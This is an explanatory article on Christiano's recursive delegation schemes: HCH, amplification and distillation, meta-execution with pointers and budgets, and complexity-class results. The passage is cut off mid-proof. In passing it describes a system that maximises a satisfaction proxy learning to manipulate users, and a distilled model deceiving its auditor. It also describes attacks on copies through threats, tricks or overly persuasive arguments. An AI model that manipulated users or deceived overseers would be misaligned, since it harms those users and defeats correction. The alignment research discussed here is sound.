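# Recursive delegation: how a bounded agent can answer harder questions by querying copies of itself, and how secure the result is

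## What is recursive delegation and what is it meant to achieve?

Recursive delegation is a method for an agent to answer questions that are too big for it to answer alone. The agent gives parts of the question to copies of itself, which can give smaller parts to further copies, and each copy returns its answer to the agent that asked it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want), developed the idea between 2016 and 2018. He hoped it would produce systems that are far more capable than the original agent but still act on that agent's intentions.

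Recursive delegation starts with a bounded agent, which is a person or a language model that can read only a limited amount of text and think for only a limited time in each call. The exact limits vary between papers. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how people split up tasks, assumes a human worker with 15 minutes per short task and considers algorithms that may call on that worker at most n times. A copy is a separate run of the same agent, and it sees only what the asker sends it. Copying a language model is easy because anyone can run the same model twice. People can't be copied, so the human version is either a thought experiment or an approximation in which different people act as the copies.

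*Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example. A person has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and has an assistant that replies "I don't know" when asked this directly. So the person asks the assistant how solubility is measured (by how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water), how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

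That is one level of delegation. To add a second level, suppose that the assistants are copies of the person, and that the copy with the sugar question has no figure for a litre. It can ask one further copy how much sugar goes into a quarter-litre glass (500 grams), ask another how many such glasses make a litre (four), multiply, and report "2 kilograms". The copy asked about the glass doesn't know that anyone is comparing sugar with salt. Because the person at the top sees only the final figure, they don't know it was calculated from a glass and would have no warning if the figure for the glass were wrong.

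### HCH

Christiano's idealised form of recursive delegation is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the post that introduced the name, describes a man, Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. In effect, it passes each question to another Hugh with the same machine, who can pass questions to another Hugh, and so on.

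Put like that, the definition is circular. Building it from the bottom makes it precise. Write H for the agent and Q for a question:

- HCH₀(Q) is the answer that H gives to Q alone.
- HCHₙ(Q) is the answer that H gives to Q when H may put questions to HCHₙ₋₁.

HCH without a number is the limit of these levels as n grows. The sugar solubility question needed HCH₂. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth described levels of this kind for a version in which a learned predictor replaces the human. He also pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes that differ in which human they use and how long each human gets to think. All of them assume that the time a person spends waiting for the copies below does not count toward that person's thinking time.

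Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, doubted that the recursion would ever produce an answer. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, every copy of Hugh does the same and nobody answers. Vaniver replied that this objection rules out only some strategies. In Vaniver's view, Hugh should answer whatever he can and split only what he cannot, perhaps noting how many times the question has already been split, and a copy that gets stuck can say so. Kennaway restated the condition as a requirement that every sub-question be smaller than the question it came from, under an ordering in which questions cannot keep getting smaller forever.

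The circular definition can also have more than one solution. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that when questions can be passed around forever, specifying the human does not uniquely determine HCH, and that someone has to rule out the bad solutions. Defining HCH level by level, starting from level 0, removes the ambiguity because each level is complete before the next one uses it. Cousin_it also raised the separate question of whether a trained approximation would settle on the right solution.

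HCH has a weak and a strong version. In weak HCH, a copy answers one question and can't be asked another. Strong HCH lets the asker return to the same copy with a follow-up, and messages may contain pointers, which are labels for other messages or agents that a copy can pass on without looking at what they stand for. The difference matters when copies need to build on each other's work. Vaniver noted that when copies talk only to the copy above and the copies below, different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times. With pointers, one copy could send a finished proof to the others. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH as also having a shared external memory, which lets the copies carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can. Zhu also warns that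 most people mean the weak version when they say HCH, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.

### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can run HCH at any great depth. If every copy asks b questions, HCHₙ takes (bⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) calls to the agent, so each further level multiplies the number of calls by roughly b. In the comments to *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it proposed a tree of ten levels in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions. A single answer would take 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. No one can test such a tree directly, but Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if messages may carry pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic.

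His way around the cost was to alternate two steps. Amplification builds a better but slower system from many calls to one agent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a human H who answers a question by putting sub-questions to several copies of the current model X and then deciding what the sub-answers add up to. Distillation turns the slow system back into a fast one: developers train a model to imitate the human and the copies together, or to produce answers that they would rate highly. A critique of the framework, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, puts the whole loop in one line:

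A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The alternation reduces the number of calls needed. Suppose model A[k] already answers as HCHₖ would. One training example for the next model then takes one call to H and b calls to A[k]. With ten sub-questions, that is eleven calls, whether k is 2 or 200. The developers need many examples in each round, but if that number stays about the same, the total number of calls grows linearly with the number of rounds instead of exponentially. At the end, one call to the last model replaces the entire tree.

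In practice the rounds can run together. Christiano and colleagues describe a single model that begins by answering at random, so its sub-answers are useless and the human can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those easy answers. The human can then use it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers in turn. As the model improves, so do the answers it is trained to copy. OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, described this as building a training signal for big tasks out of human signals for small ones.

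All of this depends on good imitation. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the imitative form of the procedure reaches HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Without these, each distillation loses some capability. Zhu compares the cycle to two steps forward and one step back, because the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified system that trained it.

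Training does not preserve the tree either. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to reach its answers in its own way, possibly with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They considered this an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient, but it is a disadvantage for security. If showing each copy only a small part of the input gives any protection, a distilled model that reads the whole input must have learned the safer behaviour to get the same protection. One reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) thought making the distillation step safe was the hardest challenge in the whole approach.

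### Supervising a system that outgrows its supervisor

Christiano wanted to use the scheme to supervise models in training. A developer who trains a model needs some signal of how well it is doing. The rules of Go provide one, and people can provide one by labelling images. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", where neither method works, such as comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person's unaided judgment may be poor, and evidence about how such systems perform arrives ten years late. Developers then tend to use a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, and a capable system that maximises the proxy may learn to manipulate the users.

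Amplification replaces the proxy with a larger deliberation. The human asks copies of the model to compare the two designs' usefulness and costs and to search for risks. The question about usefulness splits again into which groups of riders each design would serve badly, how many people would use it and how often it would break down. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, and the hope was that the model would learn these judgments along with the skill. The human's team of copies improves as the model does, so the supervisor need not fall behind. Zhu likens this to an audit in which the amplified system checks the new model's reasoning thoroughly, but only occasionally because thorough checks take a lot of work, and severely penalises any deception it finds.

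A group of agents can behave badly even if each member is good. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One set of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another set pursues views without knowing why, for instance by counting every view three times. Replying to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano also rejected the argument that a system is aligned because its parts are. His plan was to start with weak agents that are not internally optimising for anything troublesome, combine them without introducing any troublesome optimisation, and repeat.

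Christiano wanted every repetition to preserve corrigibility. A corrigible agent is honest, willing to follow instructions, and helpful in noticing and correcting mistakes. He chose this property because exact goals would probably not survive a hundred layers of delegation, whereas an agent that suspects it has misunderstood will go back and ask. Zhu attributes to Christiano the intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core that a model can learn, and that an agent with enough of it will want more. Neither is proven, and according to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his entire agenda if they were wrong.

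Within this programme, amplification has three separate aims. Capability amplification lets the agent answer harder questions by giving it more time. In Christiano's version, the original agent answers in a second and the amplified one may take a day. Reliability amplification lowers the chance of random failure by combining many calls. If an agent gets a yes-or-no question right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of eleven copies is right about 99 per cent of the time. Security amplification makes it harder to find an input on which the system behaves badly.

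An attack is an input that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a threat, a trick, or an argument that persuades far more than it should. Voting works well against random failure but doesn't help here, because eleven copies of one agent that read the same persuasive argument will tend to fall for it together. Any gain in security therefore has to come from changing what each copy reads.

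The aims can also conflict. Christiano observed that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both aims.

### From the first posts to the 2018 paper

The idea grew out of Christiano's work on training models with human ratings, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he dated his first post on that subject to 2015 and described iterated amplification as one of the techniques he had long hoped would overcome RLHF's fundamental difficulties. He first published *Humans Consulting HCH* on 29 January 2016 and thanked Yudkowsky for suggesting a recursive acronym. At the time, he offered HCH mainly as a definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", the best he knew, and admitted that it had plenty of problems.

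*Capability amplification*, from later the same year, turned the definition into a procedure that starts with a policy that does nothing. A human improves on that policy, then uses the improved policy to help make a better one, and so on. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges on something very like HCH. Christiano called the problem less tractable than his other research problems and doubted that it suited machine learning researchers.

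In October 2017, DeepMind published a working system that used a similar method, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. The program searches through possible moves with the help of a neural network, which makes it a slower but stronger player than the network alone, and then trains the network to predict the search's results. Christiano responded within the month with *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The analogy is imperfect because a game of Go ends with a winner, while nothing comparable tells a human whether a transit plan was the right one. Christiano and colleagues named this lack of an external objective as the main difference when they published the first trained version of recursive delegation in October 2018. They tested it on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and said the results gave no evidence about whether people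 can break interesting real-world questions into parts.

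## What can each copy do, and how does an answer emerge?

Meta-execution is Christiano's scheme for building a stronger agent out of many copies of a weaker one. The copies work through a decision in small steps rather than being asked for it outright, and at each step one copy says what should happen next. Christiano described the scheme as a combination of strong HCH, a way of nesting messages inside one another that he called annotated functional programming, and "a level of indirection".

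A computer works similarly. Its processor carries out one simple instruction at a time on data far too large for it to hold at once. In meta-execution, the copies replace the processor, and because they understand language, an instruction can be an ordinary sentence such as "find the smallest element of this list".

### Messages and pointers

The copies read and write only messages, which consist of text and pointers. In Christiano's code, #1 points to a message and @1 points to an agent. In an example from Ought, a copy receives the question "What is #1 × #2?" The copy can tell that somebody wants a product, but it can't see which numbers to multiply unless it opens the pointers. It can also pass a pointer on unopened, for instance by asking another copy whether #1 equals 1.

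Without pointers, each question has to contain all the text that the next copy needs. Ought points out that such a system can't even sort a list of a million elements, because the list doesn't fit in the question to the first copy. With pointers, the first copy receives only "Sort #1", where #1 refers to the list.

The list itself is a tree of small messages. Its top message might read "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2". The message that #2 points to has the same form, and so on to the end of the list. Ought stores a novel the same way, with each message holding one sentence and a pointer to the next message. Smaller objects can also be split, so a question can be a tree of words, and each word a tree of letters.

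The shape of the tree affects how long it takes to find an element. In a chain of a million messages, a copy has to open about a million pointers in a row to reach the last element. If each message instead points to the two halves of its list, the copy has to open only about twenty, because doubling one twenty times gives just over a million.

At the start, a copy can see only the text of its question's top message and which pointers that message contains. Message numbers are local to each copy, so the message that one copy sees as #3 may be #1 to another. Copies can therefore share an object only by sending a pointer to it, not by mentioning its number.

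### The four operations

From there, a copy can do four things:

- It can look at another part of the tree by opening a pointer. The text behind the pointer becomes visible, along with any further pointers in that text.
- It can spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it. The new agent has read nothing and does nothing until a message arrives.
- It can send a message to an agent and see the reply.
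- It can end its own work by composing a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question. The first copy's reply goes to the system, which acts on it.

A copy writes messages that mix text with pointers. It can also create new messages by putting part of the text in parentheses. If a copy writes "Which is larger, (the city of Paris) or (the city of Lyon)?", the recipient sees a short question with two pointers and can decide whether to open them.

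Christiano wrote the program *alba* to state the scheme exactly. It gives the person at the keyboard five commands. "View" opens a pointer, and "reply" ends the work. "Ask" spawns an agent and sends it a message, while "ask@" sends a message to an agent that already exists. "Reflect" returns a pointer to the copy that uses it, which the copy can put in its messages so that others can come back to it with questions. Users can't type numerals, so any number has to appear in words or behind a pointer. Christiano described the system as theoretical and listed "deal-breaking problems" that would keep it from being aligned if anyone ran it with powerful AI. The code is no evidence that capable agents would carry out the scheme's steps well.

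A copy learns only from its question, the pointers it opens and the replies it receives. It cannot interrupt another copy, write into a message that isn't its own or search the whole tree.

### Nothing is ever changed

Messages and agents in meta-execution are immutable, meaning no operation alters them. If a copy asks for a sorted version of list #1, the reply contains a pointer to a new list, #2, and #1 stays unsorted. A new list can share parts with the old one. For example, to put a number at the front of a long list, a copy makes one message that holds the number and points to the old list.

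The rule is less familiar when it applies to agents. If a copy asks agent A a question and A answers, the copy then has pointers to both A as it was before the question and A′, which remembers the question and the answer. In *alba*, a message to agent @7 brings back a reply from @8, and a second message to @7 reaches an agent that doesn't know about the first.

An example from Ought shows why the asker has to choose which agent to question. A copy asks agent @1 for the size of a football field, and the reply (4,351 square metres for American football) comes with a pointer to @2, which remembers that exchange. The follow-up "What about a soccer field?" therefore makes sense to @2 but not to @1. The asker can also send @2 ten follow-ups separately, and each will reach an agent that remembers the football question but not the other nine follow-ups.

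The system can save a language model's state and run the model again from that point. It can't do this with a human worker, so Ought lets a different worker continue from the written record of what the first one saw and did. Any thoughts the first worker didn't write down are lost, so workers need to leave notes.

Immutability also lets the system reuse work. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program for trying out HCH, is built on the assumption that a person who sees the same context twice will take the same action twice. It stores each action and repeats it when the context comes up again. Unopened pointers make this more useful. A copy finding the length of #1 may first ask whether #1 is empty, whatever #1 contains, so the program can reuse that step for every list. Patchwork's assumption isn't quite true of people, who can answer the same question differently on different days.

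### Budgets

Christiano added a budget to keep the process from running forever. The first copy starts with a number of operations, such as 10⁹. Opening a pointer or sending a message to an agent uses one operation. When a copy sends a message and expects a reply, it also gives the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient can return whatever it doesn't use. A copy with no budget left has to reply immediately, but it can send an error message to explain what happened and ask for more.

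No copy can create operations, so the whole tree can never use more than the first copy received. This limit ensures that the process stops even if every copy tries to pass its question on unchanged, which is a worry about HCH. Each pass uses one operation, so with a budget of 40 the question can move at most 40 times before some copy has to reply, though that reply may well be useless.

A copy often can't tell how much work a question will take. Since it gets unused operations back, it can give nearly all its operations to the copy it queries and keep only those it needs for its own next steps.

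Ought built its program without budgets, so it had to add a separate check against endless loops of stored actions. Budgets would have made that check unnecessary, but they interfere with reusing stored actions. If copies can see their remaining budget, two otherwise identical contexts with different budgets no longer match. According to Ought, Christiano dealt with this in some versions by showing copies their budget rounded to the nearest power of ten.

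Error messages cause trouble when copies pass answers on without reading them. In Ought's program, a person can use a pointer to an answer that doesn't exist yet, and the system works out the answer only when somebody opens the pointer. This saves effort, but if no answer can be found, a later copy may receive a question like "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?".

### The level of indirection

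In strong HCH with pointers, the first copy gets the user's question. In meta-execution, it instead gets the question "What should an agent in state #s do after receiving input #i?" Here #i points to the user's question, and #s points to whatever the agent remembers from earlier exchanges. The copies work out what the agent should do, and the system then does it. A system that can answer that question for every state and input can run any agent, including one that holds a conversation.

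Ought describes the same idea as a substitution in any mechanism that solves tasks by calling on a human. Wherever the mechanism would show the human some context and ask for an action, it instead creates the task "What action should we take in context #1?" and gives it to a second group of humans, who work using pointers. A tree of people then makes the decision that one person would have made, and none of them needs to read the whole context.

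Ought gives two reasons for the extra layer. First, if a person chooses a step without reading the whole context, that step fits many contexts, so the system can reuse it. Second, reading the context piece by piece may prevent a malfunction that reading all of it would have caused in a person. Christiano's hopes for security depend on this second effect.

The indirection puzzled some readers. One of them, Donovan, asked what the scheme would look like without it, and guessed that the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered. He also wondered whether the indirection mainly adds security while the rest of the scheme adds capability. Christiano's code fits Donovan's guess about the starting question. It builds the stronger agent from A in two layers, as Meta(HCH(A)). The inner layer, HCH(A), takes a message and returns a message, so without Meta a user would give it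 the question directly. Security is only one of the two reasons Ought gives for the indirection. The other is that reusing steps saves work, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

Indirection creates one more job. The first copy's reply is a message, and it may say no more than "output #b". A program can't print a pointer, so the system has to parse the reply, which it does by asking the copies narrower questions:

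- What string should the agent output?
- What is the first character of the string, and what is left when someone removes it?
- What is the character's ASCII code (the standard number for that character)?
- Is that number zero? Is it even?

Every line of questioning ends with a question with only two possible answers, such as yes and no. If the reply is anything else, the system asks again. Once it has the string, it asks what state the agent should end up in. That answer needs no parsing because a state is itself a message. The system puts it behind #s when the next input arrives.

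### Finding the smallest of four numbers

Suppose a user wants the smallest of 7, 3, 9 and 5, and the system gives the first copy 40 operations. The labels here are letters, to keep them apart from the numbers in the list. The list consists of eight messages:

- #w: "the list with first element #a and remaining elements #x"
- #x: "the list with first element #b and remaining elements #y"
- #y: "the list with first element #c and remaining elements #z"
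- #z: "the list whose only element is #d"
- #a, #b, #c and #d: "7", "3", "9" and "5"

The first copy sees the question "What should an agent in state #s do after receiving input #i?" and opens both pointers. #s points to a statement that the agent has received nothing so far, and #i points to the question "What is the smallest element of #w?" The first copy then asks a new copy, W, that second question. Opening the two pointers and asking W takes three operations, which leaves 37. The first copy keeps three and gives W the other 34. Every copy that delegates part of the list will also keep three.

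W opens #w and learns that the list has a first element, #a, and some remaining elements, #x. It doesn't know what any of them are. But the smallest element of the whole list must be either #a or the smallest element of #x, so W asks a new copy, X, for the smallest element of #x. X reasons the same way and asks Y about #y, and Y asks Z about #z. Z opens #z, finds only one element, #d, and replies "#d" without opening it.

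Y now needs to know whether #c or #d is smaller. It asks a new copy, giving it two operations, just enough to open both pointers. That copy sees 9 and 5 and replies "#d", which Y passes up to X. X asks another new copy to compare #b with #d, gets "#b" back and passes it to W. W does the same with #a and #b, and replies "#b" to the first copy, which ends the run by replying "output #b".

| Copy | What it reads after its question | Its reply | Operations received | Spent by the copy itself | Left at the end |
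|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | #s and #i | "output #b" | 40 | 3 | 21 |
| W | #w | #b | 34 | 3 | 18 |
| X | #x | #b | 29 | 3 | 18 |
| Y | #y | #d | 24 | 3 | 18 |
| Z | #z | #d | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| Comparison for Y | 9 and 5 | #d | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison for X | 3 and 5 | #b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison for W | 7 and 3 | #b | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The eight copies use 19 operations in total, and the first copy has the other 21 left when it finishes. This method takes 5n − 1 operations for a list of n numbers. The first copy uses three, the copy that reaches the last element uses one, and every other element takes five: one to open the list, two for requests, and two for the comparison. Forty operations are therefore enough for at most eight numbers. With nine, some copy would have to reply before it had finished.

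No copy sees more than two of the four numbers, and the five copies that organise the search see none. If W doubted the answer, it could ask X′, the version of X that remembers replying, how it got the answer. X′ still has the pointers #b and #d and could request a second comparison.

The first copy says "output #b" without knowing that #b is 3, so the system still has to parse the reply. The ASCII code of the character 3 is 51. The system can recover that number by asking whether it is zero, whether it is even, and what half of it is, rounded down, then repeating the questions with the half. This produces the sequence 51, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1, 0 and takes 19 questions. If we count only the operation needed to send each question, printing one digit takes as many operations as the entire search. Christiano designed for what copies could do in principle and relied on distillation for speed.

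### Why the copies may not edit anything

A system could use copies in many other ways, such as letting them change shared data as ordinary programs do. Christiano granted that many designs look equally good at first sight, but he objected that once copies are allowed to change things, it becomes unclear when they should. Whether it is safe to change an object depends on who else is using it and what they expect of it, and every program has its own conventions about that. In meta-execution, those conventions would have to be part of the original agent. If nothing ever changes, a copy only has to know what an accurate and helpful answer to its question would be. Christiano knew of no other design with such a simple rule and invited readers to suggest one.

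If Y could edit the list of four numbers, it might find the smaller of 9 and 5 by crossing out the 9. Y's answer would still be right. But if somebody later asked for the largest element of #w, the copies would answer 7 because the 9 would be gone, even though each copy would have answered its own question correctly given what it saw.

Groups of language-model agents that work on shared data do fail in this way. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on agents that read and modify the same code repositories, databases and online services, discusses two failures in which every agent acted correctly in isolation. A better model would not have prevented either. *CoAgent* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A value that an agent reads stays in its context, so if another agent then changes the original, the first agent keeps reasoning from the old value. In meta-execution, what a copy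 has read can't go out of date like this, because a changed value would be a new message with a new pointer. But a copy can still be working on an old version without knowing that a better one exists.

These papers support Christiano's diagnosis more than his remedy. They keep the shared data because agents that repair a code repository have to change it. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes borrowing transactions from database engineering, so that the surrounding software holds back an agent's changes, checks them and undoes them if necessary. *CoAgent* likewise relies on concurrency control, the general term for rules about who may read and write what, and when. In both cases, software outside the agents can enforce the rules, which weakens Christiano's claim that the conventions have to be part of the agent from the beginning. His point about simplicity holds up better, because an agent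 in such a system must consider more than whether its answer is helpful.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, using language models that hold their prompt as a variable and call themselves on parts of it. Usually, the model writes its own code to control this process, and its results accumulate in a working memory that later code can change. Roy and colleagues replaced the model's code with a small fixed set of functional operators, which split a text, apply the model to each piece and combine the results. Their version did better in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four kinds of task. It raised average accuracy by up to 21.9 percentage points and ran up to 4.1 times faster.

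Unlike the usual version, the functional version is also guaranteed to stop after a predictable number of model calls. It stops because every piece is smaller than the text it came from, whereas meta-execution needs a budget to be sure of stopping. If the functional version splits a text of length n into k parts at each level until the pieces are no longer than τ, it makes kᵈ + 1 calls, where d is log_k(n/τ) rounded up. A text four times the maximum piece length, split in two at each level, takes five calls, one at the start to identify the type of task and one for each of the four pieces.

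The functional design can't be credited with all of this, because Roy and colleagues changed two things at once. They restricted the operators, and they had a fixed planner, rather than the model, decide how to split the text and when to stop. Meta-execution has functional operations but leaves those decisions to the copies. Roy and colleagues themselves list fewer critical decisions for the model among the benefits of their design, and the improvement may have come mostly from the planner. If it did, their results would be a reason for caution about meta-execution. A stronger model might manage the decisions better, though, since the average gains were largest for the weakest models, and all nine were older open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

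The functional design makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a person using Ought's program starts a large tree of work and then realises the question was wrong. If the program allowed editing, they could correct the question and redo only the parts that depended on it. Without editing, they have to ask a new question, include a pointer to the old work, and rely on the new copies to reuse what they can. Ought wasn't sure this would be good enough, and said that if not, it would have to reconsider allowing real edits.

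Ought had already sketched an editable version. Each workspace (the record of one question and the work on it) starts with the answer "I don't know" and stays open for improvement. When someone changes an answer, the system marks the workspaces that depend on it as stale so that copies revisit them. This makes errors easier to fix but creates problems the functional version doesn't have. Something has to choose which workspace to improve next, and no copy can do so because each sees only one. Ought also had only a best guess about how budgets would work. So far, these problems support Christiano's view that other designs are messier, but they don't show that those designs are worse.

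No design can make the outside world immutable. Each message to a user changes the conversation, and the system can't undo that. Ought suggests two ways to handle this. One is a special pointer to the user that copies can't duplicate and that stops working after one message, so that only one copy at a time can speak to the user. The other is to put the transcript behind an ordinary pointer and rerun the whole computation after each message, as meta-execution does with its question about state and input. Rerunning everything takes a lot of computation unless the system tracks which earlier answers the new message affects.

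## How much can a tree of bounded copies compute?

A tree of copies can sort a list too long for any single copy to read, but this doesn't show how hard a problem the tree can solve. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by the resources needed to solve it. The two that matter here are time, the number of steps a Turing machine takes, and space, the number of memory cells it uses. Both depend on n, the length of the input. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that these resource requirements deserve attention even once we know that a problem is computable.

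A machine can reuse space but not time. Someone with one sheet of paper, a pencil and a rubber can go on calculating for years without needing a second sheet. Three classes of problems come up repeatedly:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
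- EXPTIME, which some authors write EXP, contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

Each class contains the one before it. A program that runs for n² steps can't use much more than n² cells, so P lies inside PSPACE. A program with s cells of memory can arrange them in only exponentially many ways, and it would loop forever if it returned to an earlier arrangement, so PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P. Most believe it is also larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

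### A formula with alternating variables

If x and y can each be true or false, the statement "for some x, for every y, x differs from y" is false, because y can always have the same value as x. Swapping the order to "for every y, for some x, x differs from y" makes it true. Formulas like these get hard to decide as the number of alternating variables grows. Deciding them is the standard example of a PSPACE problem, because a fast program can translate any other problem in the class into such a formula.

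A tree of copies can decide such a formula with one copy for each partial assignment, which is a choice of values for the first few variables. For the false statement above, the top copy has the formula and no values. It asks one copy to suppose that x is true and another to suppose that x is false. Each of those copies asks two more, one for each value of y. The four copies at the bottom have values for both variables, so they only need to check whether the values differ.

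The copy that supposes x is true gets a "no" for y true and a "yes" for y false. Because y is a "for every" variable, this copy needs two yeses, so it replies "no". The copy that supposes x is false replies "no" for the same reason. The top copy needs only one yes but gets none, so it answers that the statement is false, and the whole computation uses seven copies.

A formula with 20 variables needs a tree with 21 levels and 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 copies, which is HCH₂₀ with two questions per copy. Each copy holds only the formula, at most 20 truth values and two one-word replies. If the copies work one after another, at most 21 are unfinished at any moment, one on each level. Each additional variable adds one level and roughly doubles the number of copies, so a formula with 40 variables needs 41 levels and about 2.2 trillion copies.

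A copy with a "for some" variable can stop early if its first reply is yes. If every such copy in the 20-variable tree happened to ask the right question first, a true formula would need 1,024 copies on the bottom level instead of 1,048,576. The number of copies would still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### The classes claimed for HCH

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger asked which classes of problem HCH and several other alignment schemes can solve. He took the method from Irving and colleagues, who had used it to analyse debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

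Hubinger assumed that the human can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that the trained model can be arbitrarily strong, and that the human can consult the model for free during training. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in that class, the human has some strategy that would make a perfectly trained model always answer correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to check the answer. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme may access more than Hubinger proved.

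His first proof showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. For any program that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, the first copy carries out one step, writes down the new contents of the memory and sends them to another copy, which carries out the next step. When the program halts, the copies pass the answer back up. The copies form a chain rather than a tree, and the questions never get shorter. The process still ends because each question is one step closer to halting. This meets Kennaway's condition that questions must shrink under some ordering.

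An EXPTIME program can fill an exponential amount of memory, more than any copy could read or pass on. In Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), the copies therefore ask about one memory cell at a time, such as what the cell to the left of the current one contained after step 1,000,000. The step number can be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits, so a copy can read the question. That copy finds the answer by asking about the same part of the memory one step earlier.

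Taken literally, Hubinger's instructions wrongly return a cell's old symbol when the machine has just written to that cell and moved away. Returning the newly written symbol fixes the proof.

Strong HCH can solve many more problems. Hubinger placed it at R, the class of all problems that some program guaranteed to halt can solve. Pointers make this possible by letting the copies store the program's memory as two chains of small messages, one running left from the current cell and one running right. Each step touches only the front of each chain, so a copy needs to read very little however much memory the program uses. The method also works when messages are immutable, as in meta-execution, because a copy can put a new message in front of an old chain.

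On the same assumptions, a model trained simply to imitate the human would reach only P, and the proof for debate reaches PSPACE.

Readers disagreed about what these results mean for real systems. One argued that nobody can in practice build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the perfectly trained models in these proofs. If the safety arguments for HCH concern only those models, they don't cover anything developers could make. Another reader thought this took the complexity classes too literally, because the classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is probably outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P.

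The post's author accepted the main point of the first objection and concluded that such schemes need guarantees that hold even when the optimum isn't reached. Rafael Harth gave a related warning in a comment on paulfchristiano's original HCH post, saying that if every level needs its own training process, reaching the limit would take infinitely many of them. The proofs show only that HCH could solve these problems if everything went right.

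### Calls, returns and two measures of memory

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, analyse a similar scheme with a language model of fixed size in place of the ideal human. They give the model two commands:

- With "call", the model writes a question. The software pauses the current context and starts the model on a new one that contains only the question.
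- With "return", the model writes an answer. The software deletes the current context, adds the answer to the end of the context that asked, and lets the model continue from there.

The contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one. The run ends when the original context returns. This setup is essentially weak HCH with the copies running one at a time, since it has no pointers and no way to ask a follow-up question.

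In the basic version, the reply to a question replaces the question in the context where it was asked. Yang and colleagues also describe a variant that keeps the question, and another that shows every copy the original problem.

They measure memory in two ways. The active context is the length of the longest single context, and the total stored text is the length of everything on the stack. If the 20-variable formula takes up 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each copy needs another 50 for everything else, the active context is 1,050 tokens and the stack holds at most 21 × 1,050 = 22,050. Over the whole run, the copies read about 2.2 billion tokens in total. Only the 1,050 have to fit in the model's context window, because the software can store paused contexts elsewhere. Short contexts also require less computation per token, since a language model does more work on each token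 when the context is longer.

Their main theorem concerns how long a computation can be for a given size of context. If S is at least the length of the input, an active context of order S is enough for any computation whose time is at most exponential in S:

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the class of problems an ordinary program can solve in that much time. RM stands for recursive models, and its three entries are the limits on active context, depth, and the total number of generated tokens. O(S(n)) means at most a constant multiple of S(n), and ∞ means no limit.

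More precisely, the proof shows that for a computation of T steps, each context needs room for the input plus a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of T. Even a trillion steps require little extra room, because a copy can write any number up to a trillion in 40 binary digits.

### Why a short context is enough

The main proof is close to Hubinger's, although Yang and colleagues don't cite his. The proof imitates a Turing machine, which has a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state from a short fixed list. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

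The tape may be exponentially long, so no copy ever holds it. Instead, the copies answer five kinds of question about the machine after t steps:

- What state was the machine in? The copy asks for the state and the symbol under the head one step earlier, and looks up the rule.
- Where was the head? The copy asks for the same two things and for the earlier position, then adds the move.
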